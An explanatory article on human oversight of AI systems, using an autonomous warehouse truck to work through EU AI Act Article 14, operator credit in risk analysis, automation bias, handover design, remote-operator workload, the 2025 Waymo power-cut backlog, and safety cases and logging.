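According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*, the EU AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems from December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. The provider must build the oversight measures into the system or specify them for the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. The measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context of use.

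The European Commission's *Article 14*, which gives the text as amended to July 2026, lists what the provider must enable supervisors to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for unexpected behaviour
- remain aware that people tend to rely too much on a system's output, which the Act calls automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
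- decide not to use the system, or override its output
- intervene, or stop the system in a safe state with a button or similar procedure

For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with possible exceptions for police and border authorities.

The article sets no response time and no share of errors that a supervisor must catch. The truck's developer could provide a stop button, a manual and a training course and claim to have covered the whole list. The best objection would be that the article's first paragraph requires that people can "effectively" oversee the system, which a button that a supervisor has one second to press hardly allows.

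Two standards in preparation may add detail. DIN's *Information technology* (2025) lists a draft of ISO/IEC 42105, dated November 2025 and open for comment until 16 February 2026. Its title describes it as guidance for human oversight of AI systems, so developers should expect recommendations rather than requirements. The European draft EN 18229-3 contains requirements, terminology and guidance. According to StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework*, it is mainly for organisations in any sector that place AI systems on the market or put them into service. The British version, BSI's *BS EN 18229-3 AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), is dated 30 July 2026.

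A standard that covers every sector is unlikely to specify how quickly someone must stop a warehouse truck. The process industry offers more specific guidance, because chemical plants already assign a numerical value to an operator's response.

### When a person counts as protection

Process engineers use layer of protection analysis (LOPA), which starts with how often something goes wrong and multiplies this by the probability that each safeguard fails. According to Process Improvement Institute (2011), a consultancy, a safeguard may be included in the calculation only if it is independent of the original fault and of the other safeguards, can prevent the accident, is kept in working order, and is proven to achieve the claimed probability of failure. The plant must also document and regularly audit all of this. These rules lead to five conditions for the truck's supervisor.

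| Condition | Question | How the truck could fail it |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Can the supervisor see the danger? | A rack hides the person from the camera |
| Time | Is there enough time for a slow but reasonable response? | The supervisor has one second |
| Competence | Has the supervisor practised this response recently? | The last exercise was two years ago |
| Authority | May the supervisor stop the truck without asking anyone? | The shift manager complains about every needless stop |
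| Independence | Does the supervisor's protection still work when the AI fails? | The console shows only the network's "no person" |

When a safety function depends on an operator's action, HSE, the British workplace safety regulator, treats the operator as part of the safety-related system. This matches the broad reading of functional safety rather than Lundteigen's narrower definition. HSE says that designers typically assume a one-in-ten chance that the operator fails to take the correct action, even in a well-designed system. Assuming a lower chance requires exceptional care with alarms, instructions and training, and continued monitoring of these arrangements.

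Claiming more than a tenfold risk reduction also changes how the regulator classifies the alarm. HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions* treats an alarm and the operator's response as a low-integrity function if together they reduce the risk by a factor of up to 10. If the reduction is larger, they count as a safety instrumented system, the process industry's term for automatic protection such as an emergency shutdown.

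Practice varies more than these rules suggest. AIChE's *Using Alarms As An Independent Layer of Protection* reports that some engineers give an operator's response no credit, while others credit it with reducing risk by a factor of more than 10. The Health and Safety Laboratory (2016), HSE's research laboratory, counts operator actions as part of the plant's ordinary control system, which may be credited with a factor of less than 10 as a protection layer. It adds that IEC 61511, the process industry's functional safety standard, gives little or no help with including human factors in the analysis. The tenfold reduction is therefore best understood as a convention, since it doesn't measure how well a particular operator performs.

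Operators also have an advantage over automatic protection. Process Improvement Institute (2026) argues that they can be an excellent safeguard because they can recognise a false alarm and prevent a needless shutdown.

A tenfold credit would be attractive to the truck's developer because the network would be allowed to miss one person in 200,000 instead of one in two million. A test without misses would then need 600,000 encounters instead of 6 million, which a fleet of 100 trucks would finish in 125 days instead of 3.4 years.

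But the credit is for responding to an alarm, and a network that fails to detect a person doesn't raise one. If the laser scanner detects the person, it could raise the alarm, but it can also stop the truck faster than any supervisor.

The credit suits slower problems better, such as a dirty scanner. In the earlier example, dirt blinds a scanner once in 100,000 hours, or ten times in a million. If an AI diagnosis detects 95% of these cases and the supervisor responds correctly to nine alarms in ten, together they handle 85.5% of them. This leaves about 1.5 blinded scanners per million hours, which exceeds the truck's limit of one. A perfect diagnosis would still leave one, because the supervisor would respond incorrectly to one alarm in ten.

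It would be better for the truck to stop itself when the alarm sounds, leaving only the 0.5 cases the AI misses. The supervisor can then check whether the alarm was false, a task well suited to a person. The truck should still test the scanner on a reference target before restarting, because a supervisor who wrongly dismissed one in ten real alarms would bring the total back to about 1.5.

### How supervisors respond to wrong advice

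The tenfold credit assumes that the supervisor's mistakes are independent of the system's, which automation bias undermines. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which radiologists assessed mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell from about 80% to between 20% and 45%. Experience reduced the effect but didn't eliminate it.

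A supervisor can only prevent harm when the AI is wrong, so the relevant figures are the lower ones. Someone who makes the right decision 80% of the time reduces errors by a factor of 5. At 20% to 45%, the factor is only 1.3 to 1.8. These numbers don't transfer to the truck, because reading a mammogram is harder than spotting a person in an aisle. But the experiment shows that testing supervisors without the AI can greatly overstate their value.

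A better AI can make this problem worse. The same paper cites a 2022 study by Dell'Acqua, in which recruiters with a high-quality AI examined CVs less carefully and performed worse than recruiters with a deliberately imperfect one. The truck's supervisor would have even less reason to stay alert. If the network only just meets its target, a fleet of 100 trucks has one dangerous miss in 10,000 hours of operation. A supervisor who works 2,000 hours a year would therefore face one about every five years.

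People also give too little weight to correct AI advice, as they did in a 2023 study cited in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*. On the truck, this would lead to needless interventions, which make the supervisor a net risk when the network is good.

### What experiments on people and AI show together

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, analysed 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. They expressed each result as Hedges' g, the difference between two groups' average performance in standard deviations. People with AI performed better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (g = −0.23).

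The result depended heavily on whether the person or the AI performed better alone. The combination beat both when the person was better (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with one research team's experiments, in which the AI was 73% accurate on two tasks.

| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
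| Recognising fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

People who are better at a task may also be better at judging when to trust the AI. In over 95% of the systems, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, which closely resembles approving each decision.

These results give reason to doubt that a supervisor would make the truck safer, because a network that meets its target is almost certainly better than a tired supervisor at a screen. But most of the experiments measured overall performance, which might count a missed person and a needless stop equally. A supervisor who prevented one collision but caused ten harmless stops would lower the system's accuracy but improve its safety. The results also varied widely between experiments, so the average is a poor predictor for any particular system.

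The pattern has persisted with newer AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on generative AI. Humans and AI together did better than humans alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (g = −0.35). The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 measured effects, because few experiments tested the AI by itself. Its margin of error overlaps with that of the earlier result, so it isn't good evidence that the loss has grown. The agents may also have made mistakes, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage.

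Dividing the work between a person and an AI may be better than having the person check all of it. The 2026 analysis found better results when people and AI handled different parts of a task, although this finding is exploratory. The 2024 analysis included only three experiments with a fixed division of this kind, too few for a clear result. On the truck, the network could detect people, and the supervisor could decide which aisles are suitable for trucks that day.

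### Whether supervisors lose their skill

A supervisor who relies on the AI for months may also become worse at doing the task without it. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) summarises a study by Budzyń and colleagues at four Polish centres that introduced an AI detection tool. In examinations done without AI, the share in which the 19 doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% of 795 in the three months before the tool was introduced to 22.4% of 648 in the three months after.

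Each doctor had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so the fall is worrying. But the study was observational, and the patients in the two periods differed. Zhou notes that the study didn't report how long the doctors spent examining the bowel, which could strongly affect how much they found. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, adds seasonal variation and other trends over time as possible explanations.

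A later trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no such loss. It followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after they used an AI tool, and measured how often they found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
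| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, the inexperienced doctors did neither better nor worse once the AI was removed. The trial is more reassuring than the Polish study because it compared the same doctors across planned phases. But it is small, and for the experienced doctors the margin of error includes a fall to about 23%, nearly as large as the fall in the Polish study. A commentary on a third study, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, also presents the evidence as reassuring.

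Loss of skill is therefore plausible but not established. Truck supervisors are probably at greater risk than these doctors, who kept examining patients themselves. A supervisor who only watches gets almost no practice at intervening, so the developer should schedule exercises even if the medical evidence remains mixed.

### Whether compulsory oversight gives false assurance

Critics argue that requiring a human supervisor can make people believe a system is safe when it isn't. An expert quoted in *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, an article from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, warns that "too many people perceive human oversight as a panacea." The truck's developer might use the supervisor to justify testing the network less thoroughly, and the buyer might accept this because someone is watching. If the supervisor can't realistically intervene, the truck is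 then more dangerous than it would have been without a supervisor, and the supervisor may be blamed for an accident.

The records can reinforce this false confidence. A log with 10,000 approved restarts and no refusals might mean that every restart was safe, or that the supervisor had stopped checking them.

Article 14 directs human oversight particularly at risks that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements, so the supervisor is an addition to other protection. An assessor can apply this to the truck by asking whether it would still meet its target if the supervisor fell asleep. If it wouldn't, the developer is relying on the supervisor and must show that all five conditions are met.

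Supporters of oversight also propose better interfaces, training and limits on workload. The evidence on interfaces is mixed. Showing people an explanation or the AI's confidence made no significant difference in the 2024 analysis. In the 2026 analysis, explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone, but this too was an exploratory finding. A simpler measure for the truck would be to show the supervisor the camera image first and the network's output only after the supervisor has decided. This keeps the network from influencing the decision but makes deciding slower.

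Training is unlikely to be enough on its own, since even experienced radiologists followed wrong suggestions. Workload limits are easier to justify because a developer can calculate them. If each restart request takes ten seconds to check, 100 trucks keep one supervisor busy 56% of the time. With 200 trucks, checking the requests would take 67 minutes an hour, so the supervisor could keep up only by checking less carefully.

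The most convincing way to show that a supervisor reduces the risk is to measure their performance with planted faults. For example, when a truck needs approval to restart, the console occasionally shows a recording with a person in the aisle, and the software keeps the truck stationary whatever the supervisor decides. If the supervisor refuses 29 such requests in a row, the zero-failure rule supports a claim, at 95% confidence, that they miss fewer than one in ten. At one planted fault per shift, this takes about six weeks. Supporting a claim of fewer than one in 100 would take 299 correct refusals in a row and more than a year.

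A supervisor who misses one planted fault in 20 on average has only a 23% chance of catching 29 in a row. The faults must also be varied and realistic, because a supervisor will soon learn to recognise a test that always puts the same mannequin in the same aisle.

Planting faults also makes the supervisor more alert, since someone who expects a fault every shift will watch more carefully than someone who might wait five years for a real failure. This is useful, but the test result holds only while the testing continues. If the operator stops planting faults to save time, the developer should withdraw the credit for the supervisor.

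## Designing the transfer of control between machine and person

A supervisor who catches every planted fault can't prevent an accident unless the truck responds to their commands in time. The technical specification *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (ISO/IEC TS 8200, 2024) defines controllability as the property that lets a controller intervene in how an AI system functions, and treats it as a technical prerequisite for human oversight. The controller can be an authorised person or another external agent, so a remote operator and the truck's software limiter both qualify.

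In the hazard ratings of ISO 26262, controllability means how well the people involved can avert harm. It has four classes, from C0 (generally controllable) to C3 (difficult or uncontrollable). *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (Shinde, Hajieghrary and colleagues, 2026) points out that these classes assume an attentive driver, so they do not apply directly to vehicles that drive without one. If a supplier rates a brake fault as easy to control, the developer of a driverless truck should check whether that rating assumes a driver. The paper proposes extending controllability to cover the vehicle's own fallback and how predictable its behaviour is to others.

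### What the controller must be able to see and do

TS 8200 sets two conditions for controllability. The system must be able to represent its state to the controller, and it must accept and execute the controller's instructions.

A state is a stage of operation, such as driving or waiting for help. According to ISO/IEC, a controller can observe a system's state by requesting values from the system, receiving its signals or watching its physical behaviour. Each state should last long enough for people to test and act on it. The specification also warns that a deep learning system can always have unidentified states, because its developers cannot determine every output in advance. The truck's developer should therefore define its states by things that simple software can measure, such as speed, load height and who has control, rather than by the network's outputs.

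A control point is a part of the interface where a controller can act, such as a switch or a software function. The span of control is the set of control points available for a particular purpose. To help a truck past a fallen carton, a remote operator needs to steer it and drive it slowly, but does not need to change the laser scanner's settings. If the operator could also change those settings, one mistake could remove the truck's protection.

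TS 8200 also defines a safe state more strictly than is usual in functional safety. The state must not have or lead to unwanted consequences or loss of control. A truck that stands still after losing its radio link may pose a tolerable risk, but it fails this definition because it can no longer receive instructions. The stricter definition is useful because the risk can change. If the truck has stopped in front of a fire exit and a fire starts, someone has to be able to move it by hand.

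### Handing over without a gap

A controller engages by taking over a set of control points and disengages by releasing them. If the AI driving a truck releases the steering before the operator takes it, nobody is steering. If the operator takes it first, the truck may receive two sets of commands. The handover should therefore be an atomic operation, which ISO/IEC defines as one that is guaranteed to be either performed or not performed. Until the handover is complete, the previous controller or the fallback keeps control.

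The handover has four steps: detect the need, warn the person, confirm that the person has control, and bring the equipment to a safe state if nobody responds. In cars with automated lane keeping, for example, a transition demand tells the driver to take over. Under *UN Regulation No 157* (2021), such a system can steer, accelerate and brake for extended periods without further commands from the driver, and it has primary control while it is active.

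The driver may be looking at something else when the car demands that they take over. The United Nations text requires the car to suspend on-board displays that the driver is using for other activities as soon as it issues the demand. This is more effective than showing a small warning symbol beside a film. WP.29's later *Proposal for the 01 series of amendments* (2022) raised the maximum speed to 130 km/h and added provisions on lane changes and on minimal risk manoeuvres, which reduce the danger when the driver does not take over.

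The truck has an easier fallback because it can usually stop first and request help afterwards. Its developer might define these four states.

| State | Who controls the driving | What ends the state |
|---|---|---|
| Driving | The AI, within the limiter | The AI cannot continue, for example because a carton blocks the aisle |
| Waiting | Nobody; the brakes hold the truck | An operator confirms control, or ten minutes pass |
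| Remote driving | The operator, within the limiter | The operator hands back control, or the link fails |
| Out of service | A trained person beside the truck | That person checks the truck and releases it |

Confirming control is the easiest step to get wrong. ISO/IEC points out that there can be uncertainty on both sides of a transfer. The truck's software may not detect whether the operator is paying attention or whether a command arrived late, and the operator may not know why the truck stopped or how old the video image is. If the video is half a second late, a truck moving at 2 m/s is 1 m ahead of where it appears.

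An operator can press an "accept" button without looking at the scene, so it would be better to have them mark the obstacle on the camera image. It would also be better to hand over control only if the link is fast enough. The return to the AI needs a similar check, because otherwise an operator could steer the truck around one carton and hand it back in front of another.

Each transfer also takes time and energy, adds complexity, and can have irreversible side effects. For the truck, the main drawback is having to stand still. Handing over control while it turns with a raised load could cause a sudden steering correction, so waiting until it has stopped is simpler and safer.

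### Why the slowest responders set the time budget

If the equipment has to keep moving during a handover, the developer must decide how long the person may take to respond. The average response time is a poor guide, because a few people usually take much longer.

Suppose half of all operators take control within 4 s and the times follow a log-normal distribution, a common model for such skewed data. With a spread chosen for illustration, the mean is 4.8 s and the standard deviation is 3.2 s. The table compares the effects of different time budgets for the truck at 2 m/s and a car at 130 km/h.

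| Time budget | Share of people who respond too late | Distance the truck travels | Distance the car travels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.8 s (the mean) | 38% | 10 m | 170 m |
| 10.7 s | 5% | 21 m | 390 m |
| 16.2 s | 1% | 32 m | 580 m |
| 25.5 s | 0.1% | 51 m | 920 m |

If the time budget equaled the mean response time, more than a third of responses would be late. Reducing late responses from 5% to 1% requires adding 5.5 s to the budget, even though the typical response time is unchanged.

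Even with the longest time budget, some people will respond too late, so the fallback has to be safe when used as often as the system will need it. If a car issues one transition demand an hour and 1% of drivers respond too late, it needs its fallback once every 100 hours. Stopping in a motorway lane that often could be a serious hazard. The truck would have to detect a problem about 35 m ahead to allow for the distance it travels in 16.2 s plus its stopping distance, but in the earlier example people first become visible at 4.6 m. The truck should therefore never rely on a handover to avoid a person. It should stop by itself, so that a slow response only delays the truck.

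Response times are hard to interpret without knowing how they were measured. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) describes how people who monitor automation can lose track of the situation and perform poorly, for reasons including lapses in vigilance, misplaced trust, poor feedback from the system and lower engagement as automation increases. Someone who has just started an experiment and expects a warning is likely to respond faster than someone four hours into a quiet shift. A developer should therefore ask what participants were doing before the warning, whether they expected it, and whether response time was measured to the first touch of the controls or to the first correct action. The last distinction matters because a person can touch the controls long before understanding the situation.

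Small studies also tend to miss the slowest people. A test with 30 participants has a 74% chance of including nobody from the slowest 1%. As with the planted faults, supporting a claim of fewer than one late response in 100 takes 299 on-time responses in a row.

### Emergency stops and ordinary stops

A person who only needs to stop the truck doesn't have to take over driving it. *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* likewise distinguishes between stopping a software agent and taking control of it.

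The 2025 paper distinguishes interruption, which pauses or stops the agent, from takeover, in which the user takes control of the task. According to the paper, an interruption works well only if the designer has decided what happens to an action in progress. The agent might abort it at once, finish the current step or undo it.

An emergency stop and an ordinary stop differ in whether the machine finishes what it is doing before it halts. If a truck is placing a pallet on a rack, an ordinary stop lets it set the pallet down, move clear and halt. An emergency stop halts it immediately, leaving the pallet half on the rack, because someone's arm may be in the way.

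The two also differ in how hard they brake. From 2 m/s, an emergency stop takes the usual 2.6 m, but an ordinary stop at half the braking rate takes 4.6 m. If a person is standing 3 m ahead, the machine stops 40 cm short of them in an emergency stop but hits them at about 1.3 m/s in an ordinary one. The operator's console should therefore make it hard to confuse the two buttons.

An emergency stop should act on the brakes without going through the driving software, since that software may have failed. TS 8200 defines a controller as an authorised person or agent, and the warehouse should authorise everyone for this one control point. After a stop, the truck should stay stationary until someone deliberately resets it on the spot. A remote operator should not be able to cancel a stop triggered by a worker beside the truck, because the worker may be trapped out of the camera's view.

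Another weakness of a remote emergency stop is that it depends on the radio link. The truck can compensate by checking for a regular signal from the console and stopping if the signal disappears. If it waits 0.3 s before reacting, it travels another 60 cm, which the developer has to add to the stopping distance.

### When the person and the software disagree

Suppose the operator orders the truck forward because the camera shows only plastic film hanging from a pallet, but the scanner reports an obstacle and the limiter blocks the command. For the truck, the more cautious command should normally prevail, because a wrong start can injure someone, while a needless stop only delays work by a minute. The same rule lets a person stop the truck when the scanner reports a clear path.

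Road vehicle rules divide authority according to who is driving. Driver control assistance systems perform only part of the driving, and a separate United Nations regulation requires that their support not adversely affect the driver's control over the vehicle. An automated lane keeping system, however, has primary control while it is active. Neither arrangement settles every conflict. Software can justifiably overrule a trained person for a few seconds, as the F-16's ground collision system shows.

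The cautious rule fails when stopping is dangerous, as with the truck in front of the fire exit. The developer then needs to provide a limited override. A trained person with a clear view of the truck's path could walk beside it and hold down a button to move it at no more than 0.3 m/s, the limit for muted detection in the 2020 edition of ISO 3691-4. A remote operator should not have this override, because the scanner may have correctly detected a person whom a rack or a dirty lens hides from the camera.

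The warehouse should also count how often people use the override. If staff need it ten times a shift, they will soon press the button out of habit, and the better solution is to remove the plastic film.

Two people can also disagree about what the truck should do. Anyone may stop it, but only one person at a time should be able to drive it, and the console should show who that is.

### One operator for twenty trucks

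*Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (2020) lists three key requirements for remote control: a qualified human operator, a two-way communication link and monitoring information. A fleet could meet all three and still leave its trucks waiting for an operator, because none of the requirements concerns how many requests one operator can handle.

If 20 trucks each request help once an hour and each request takes 90 s, one operator has 1,800 s of work an hour and is busy half the time. Requests arrive at random, so they sometimes overlap and trucks have to wait. A standard queueing formula, which overestimates somewhat for small fleets, gives an average wait of 45 s. With 30 trucks, the operator is busy 75% of the time and the average wait triples to 2 minutes 15 s.

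These averages assume that the trucks need help independently of one another. If the warehouse lighting fails, all 20 cameras lose their view and the requests arrive together. The last truck then waits 28.5 minutes while the operator helps the other 19.

| Operators | Share of time each is busy in a normal hour | Longest wait if all 20 trucks request help at once |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 28.5 minutes |
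| 2 | 25% | 13.5 minutes |
| 5 | 10% | 4.5 minutes |
| 20 | 2.5% | None |

Under the ten-minute limit in the earlier table of states, one operator would reach only seven trucks in time. The other 13 would go out of service, and someone would have to walk to each one. If the lights stayed off and the trucks needed help again in the next dark aisle, the queue might never clear.

Hiring enough operators for the worst case is expensive, and operators who are busy only 10% of the time are likely to lose attention. Reducing the number of decisions they have to make is more sensible. One command could send every truck slowly to the nearest parking bay, while the scanners, which need no lighting, continue to protect people. The developer would first have to show that the trucks can drive there safely without their cameras. The command would also need a careful check before use, like any rule that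 applies to the whole fleet.

If each truck needs individual help to move, the operator should first free any truck that blocks an exit or other trucks. With a strict first-come, first-served queue, the operator could spend 90 s on a truck that still can't leave the aisle.

### The San Francisco power cut

Waymo's driverless taxis ran into a similar problem on 20 December 2025. Fortune (2025) reports that a fire at a substation cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco. Some taxis stopped at intersections where the traffic lights were out, and others stopped in the middle of the intersections, so drivers had to swerve around the taxis. Waymo temporarily suspended its service.

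Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop but occasionally request confirmation from a person, according to a company statement quoted by Stanford CIS, a research centre on law and technology. The cars successfully crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the outage caused a spike in requests and a backlog that delayed some responses.

As in the warehouse lighting failure, one cause produced many requests at the same time. A queue formed even though the person only had to confirm a choice, which is less work than remote driving. If one in ten of those 7,000 crossings had led to a request, and each request had taken 90 s as in the warehouse, the staff would have faced 17.5 hours of work. Both assumptions are illustrative, but the calculation shows how requests that are rare for each car can overwhelm a team when thousands of crossings change at once.

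The 7,000 crossings are Waymo's own count of successes, so they don't show how long the cars that needed help had to wait. The company's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) attributes the city-wide gridlock primarily to the scale of the outage and the number of disabled lights. That is plausible, because dark signals slow human drivers too, but it doesn't explain why some of the cars stopped inside intersections and made the gridlock worse.

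Stanford CIS also notes that some of the taxis were blocking one another. Some cars might have to be freed before others, which is difficult if the remote assistance treats each car as independent. The truck operator has the same problem in a narrow aisle.

Bloomberg's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025) reports that Waymo promised to make its software handle outages better. Reducing the need for requests for help is a more lasting remedy than adding staff, but it works only for causes the developers have foreseen, so the fleet still needs a plan for the next surge. The most important part of that plan is where the vehicles wait. A truck that pulls into a passing bay before requesting help can wait half an hour without blocking anyone, while one that stops across a junction causes trouble within a minute.

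### Testing the handover

TS 8200 separates functional from non-functional testing of controllability and includes validation after the fact. For the truck, functional tests would check that every command has the right effect in every state. Non-functional tests would measure how quickly commands take effect over both weak and good radio links. A single truck with an alert operator could pass both kinds of test, but the results would show nothing about the queue.

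The developer should therefore stage the awkward cases deliberately:

- nobody answers the request
- the link fails halfway through a handover
- two operators accept the same truck at the same moment
- all 20 trucks request help together, with the lights off

The specification also has levels of controllability. A single level for the whole truck could hide differences between controls, because an operator might be able to stop it anywhere but steer it only where the radio link is fast. A buyer should ask which control points work in which states and places.

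Once the trucks are in service, the warehouse can compare its assumptions with what happens. If a request takes 120 s instead of the assumed 90 s, the operator is busy two-thirds of the time, and the last truck in a lighting failure waits 38 minutes.

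## Keeping records, assigning responsibility and approving changes

Suppose a truck hits a standing worker at 2 m/s while a remote supervisor is on duty. The truck's log shows that an alarm appeared on the supervisor's console 1.2 s before the collision, when the truck was 2.4 m from the worker and needed 2.6 m to stop. Pressing the stop button instantly would have cut the impact speed to about 0.6 m/s, but a more realistic response after 1.5 s would have come too late. The shift report notes only that the alarm appeared and that the supervisor didn't press the button, which makes the supervisor look responsible.

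To assign responsibility fairly, an investigator has to know who could have prevented the accident and what they knew at the time. Other people's decisions left the supervisor only 1.2 s to act, but the supervisor is the easiest person to blame because they were the last one who could have intervened.

| Party | What it could have changed | Records of what it knew |
|---|---|---|
| Developer of the network | Training data, alarm thresholds | Test results for each posture, known gaps in the data |
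| Truck manufacturer | Speed, limiter, brakes | Hazard analysis, brake tests |
| Warehouse operator | Aisles, lighting, staffing | Near-miss reports, complaints, maintenance records |
| Remote supervisor | Stop commands, approval of restarts | What the console displayed, and when |

The log can also be evidence against the supervisor, for example if it shows that an alarm appeared 20 s before the collision and they dismissed it. Even then, the investigator should check how many false alarms the console had displayed that day. If 300 of the previous 301 alarms were false, whoever set the alarm threshold shares the responsibility.

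### Claims, arguments and evidence

The safety case is the main record of what the developer knew before the accident. It contains claims about safety, evidence such as test results, and arguments for why the evidence supports the claims. The developer might claim that the truck stops within 2.6 m and cite 200 brake tests. The developer then has to explain why those tests cover worn brakes, full loads and wet floors. If the team ran every test on a dry floor, the results may be correct but they don't support the claim.

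Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues (2025), in *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles*, describe Assurance 2.0, a newer approach that adds defeaters, which are reasons why a claim might be false. The developer must either refute each defeater or openly accept it as a remaining risk. This encourages the team to look for problems instead of only collecting favourable results. Chen and colleagues also note that teams sometimes write the argument to document decisions they have already made. An assessor can check for this by comparing dates. If the developers set an acceptance criterion after the test, they may have based it on the result.

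*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) describes a method for building a safety case for a machine-learning component. The method has six stages, each of which produces its own part of the argument.

| Stage | Work on the truck's network |
|---|---|
| Scoping | Decide what the network must achieve, given the truck's other protection |
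| Safety requirements | Turn "detect people in time" into measurable limits |
| Data management | Collect separate data for development, internal tests and verification |
| Model learning | Train the network and check it on the internal test data |
| Model verification | Test it on data that had no influence on training |
| Deployment | Install it in the truck and test the two together |

AMLAS covers only the learned component. Its argument rests on the explicit assumption that the requirements passed down from the whole system are correct. If the truck's hazard analysis leaves out people who step in from the side, even a flawless AMLAS case for the network will have the same gap. The scoping stage must also account for any human supervisor, including the tendency to trust the machine too much.

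*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents a complete AMLAS safety case for SMIRK, a system that brakes a simulated car for pedestrians. AMLAS calls for 34 pieces of evidence, and the case was large even though the team restricted the car to very simple conditions. Despite the title, the case supports a claim of safety only in simulation.

Two of the team's lessons apply directly to the truck. The first is that simulated data are particularly weak as negative examples (images without a pedestrian), probably because a simulated scene contains only the objects that somebody modelled. A network that ignores all of those objects may still brake for real plastic film. The second lesson concerns the formula used to select the best of several trained networks. If one network misses 1 person and makes 10 false stops in a test, while another misses 5 people and makes 2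 false stops, a formula that counts all errors equally would favour the second network. The safety case should therefore include the formula and the reasons for it.

### UL 4600 and independent assessment

UL 4600 is a standard for autonomous vehicles and other products that operate without human supervision. UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Vehicle Technology* (2023) reports that the third edition added autonomous trucking. The standard requires a safety case for the whole product, so it covers much more than AMLAS.

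UL 4600 also lets the author of the safety case decide what "safe" means. According to *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), a product is "safe" under the standard if its remaining risk is acceptable as the safety case defines it. The truck's developer could set the limit at ten dangerous failures in a million hours instead of one and still write a consistent safety case. Long lists of prompts partly compensate for this freedom by making the author consider unusual conditions, but a buyer should still read the definition of "safe" before the evidence.

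This freedom makes the assessor's role more important. IEC 61508 requires an independent functional safety assessment, and according to the Bureau of Indian Standards text of TR 5469, the usual techniques, such as checklists and failure analysis, are applicable to AI. An assessor can use a checklist to confirm that the developer tested for dim light, but must also know enough about machine learning to judge whether the test images were adequate.

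*Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*, unofficial answers by a principal contributor to the standard, explains that UL 4600 requires an independent assessor, who may work for the same company as the developers. The assessor mainly audits whether the safety case is complete and traceable, while experts from the development team assess the technical details. An independent audit could so confirm that every claim has evidence without establishing that the evidence is strong enough. UL reports that the second edition, published in 2022, revised the provisions on external and independent assessment, so buyers should check the current wording. They should also ask whether the assessor can stop a release and whether anyone outside the development team has examined the data.

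### A short safety case for the truck

If the network alone commands the stop, the main claim might be that a truck moving at up to 2 m/s in this warehouse's indoor aisles fails to stop for a person less than once in a million hours, counting only cases where it had room to stop. This claim depends on five others.

| Claim | Evidence | Possible defeater |
|---|---|---|
| The hazard list is sufficiently complete | Two separate searches | Both searches used a description that leaves out battery charging |
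| The truck stops within 2.6 m | Tests with worn brakes, full loads and wet floors | An oil spill makes the floor more slippery than in the tests |
| **The network misses at most one person in two million (weakest link)** | 6 million encounters without a miss | The encounters don't resemble those in this warehouse |
| Every truck runs the tested network | A check of the version at each start | The check reads the version label but not the network itself |
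| The warehouse still matches the tests | Regular checks of lighting, clothing and traffic | Something changes that nobody measures |

The developer could complete the brake tests within weeks, but a fleet of 100 trucks needs 3.4 years to encounter 6 million people. If the developer has only 30,000 encounters without a miss at release, those encounters support a miss rate below one in 10,000, which is 200 times the limit. More brake tests would not compensate for this, because the main claim fails if any of the five supporting claims fails. Averaging the developer's confidence across the five would hide the problem.

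The table also allocates all permitted failures to the network, but UL 4600 strongly recommends adding up the risks of the whole product. If the brakes and wiring account for 0.3 dangerous failures in a million hours, only 0.7 remain for the network. The network is then allowed to miss at most one person in 2.9 million, and the test grows to 8.6 million encounters.

The best way to repair the weakest link in the safety case is to change the design. Hawkins and colleagues note that adding redundant components that don't use machine learning can reduce what is required of the learned component. If a conventional laser scanner stops the truck, the safety case needs evidence about the scanner instead of the claim about one person in two million. Existing standards already describe how to produce that evidence.

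### What the truck should record

An investigator should be able to reconstruct what the truck detected, what each component did and what people could have done about it.

| Record | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|
| Camera images and scanner data | Was the person visible? |
| Versions of the network, limiter and settings | Was this the system that the developer tested? |
| The network's outputs and the monitor's alarms | Did the network miss the person, and did anything indicate that it might? |
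| Limiter interventions and brake commands | Did the truck try to stop, and when? |
| Requests for control, acceptances and releases | Who was driving? |
| Console displays, button presses and overrides | What did the supervisor see and do? |

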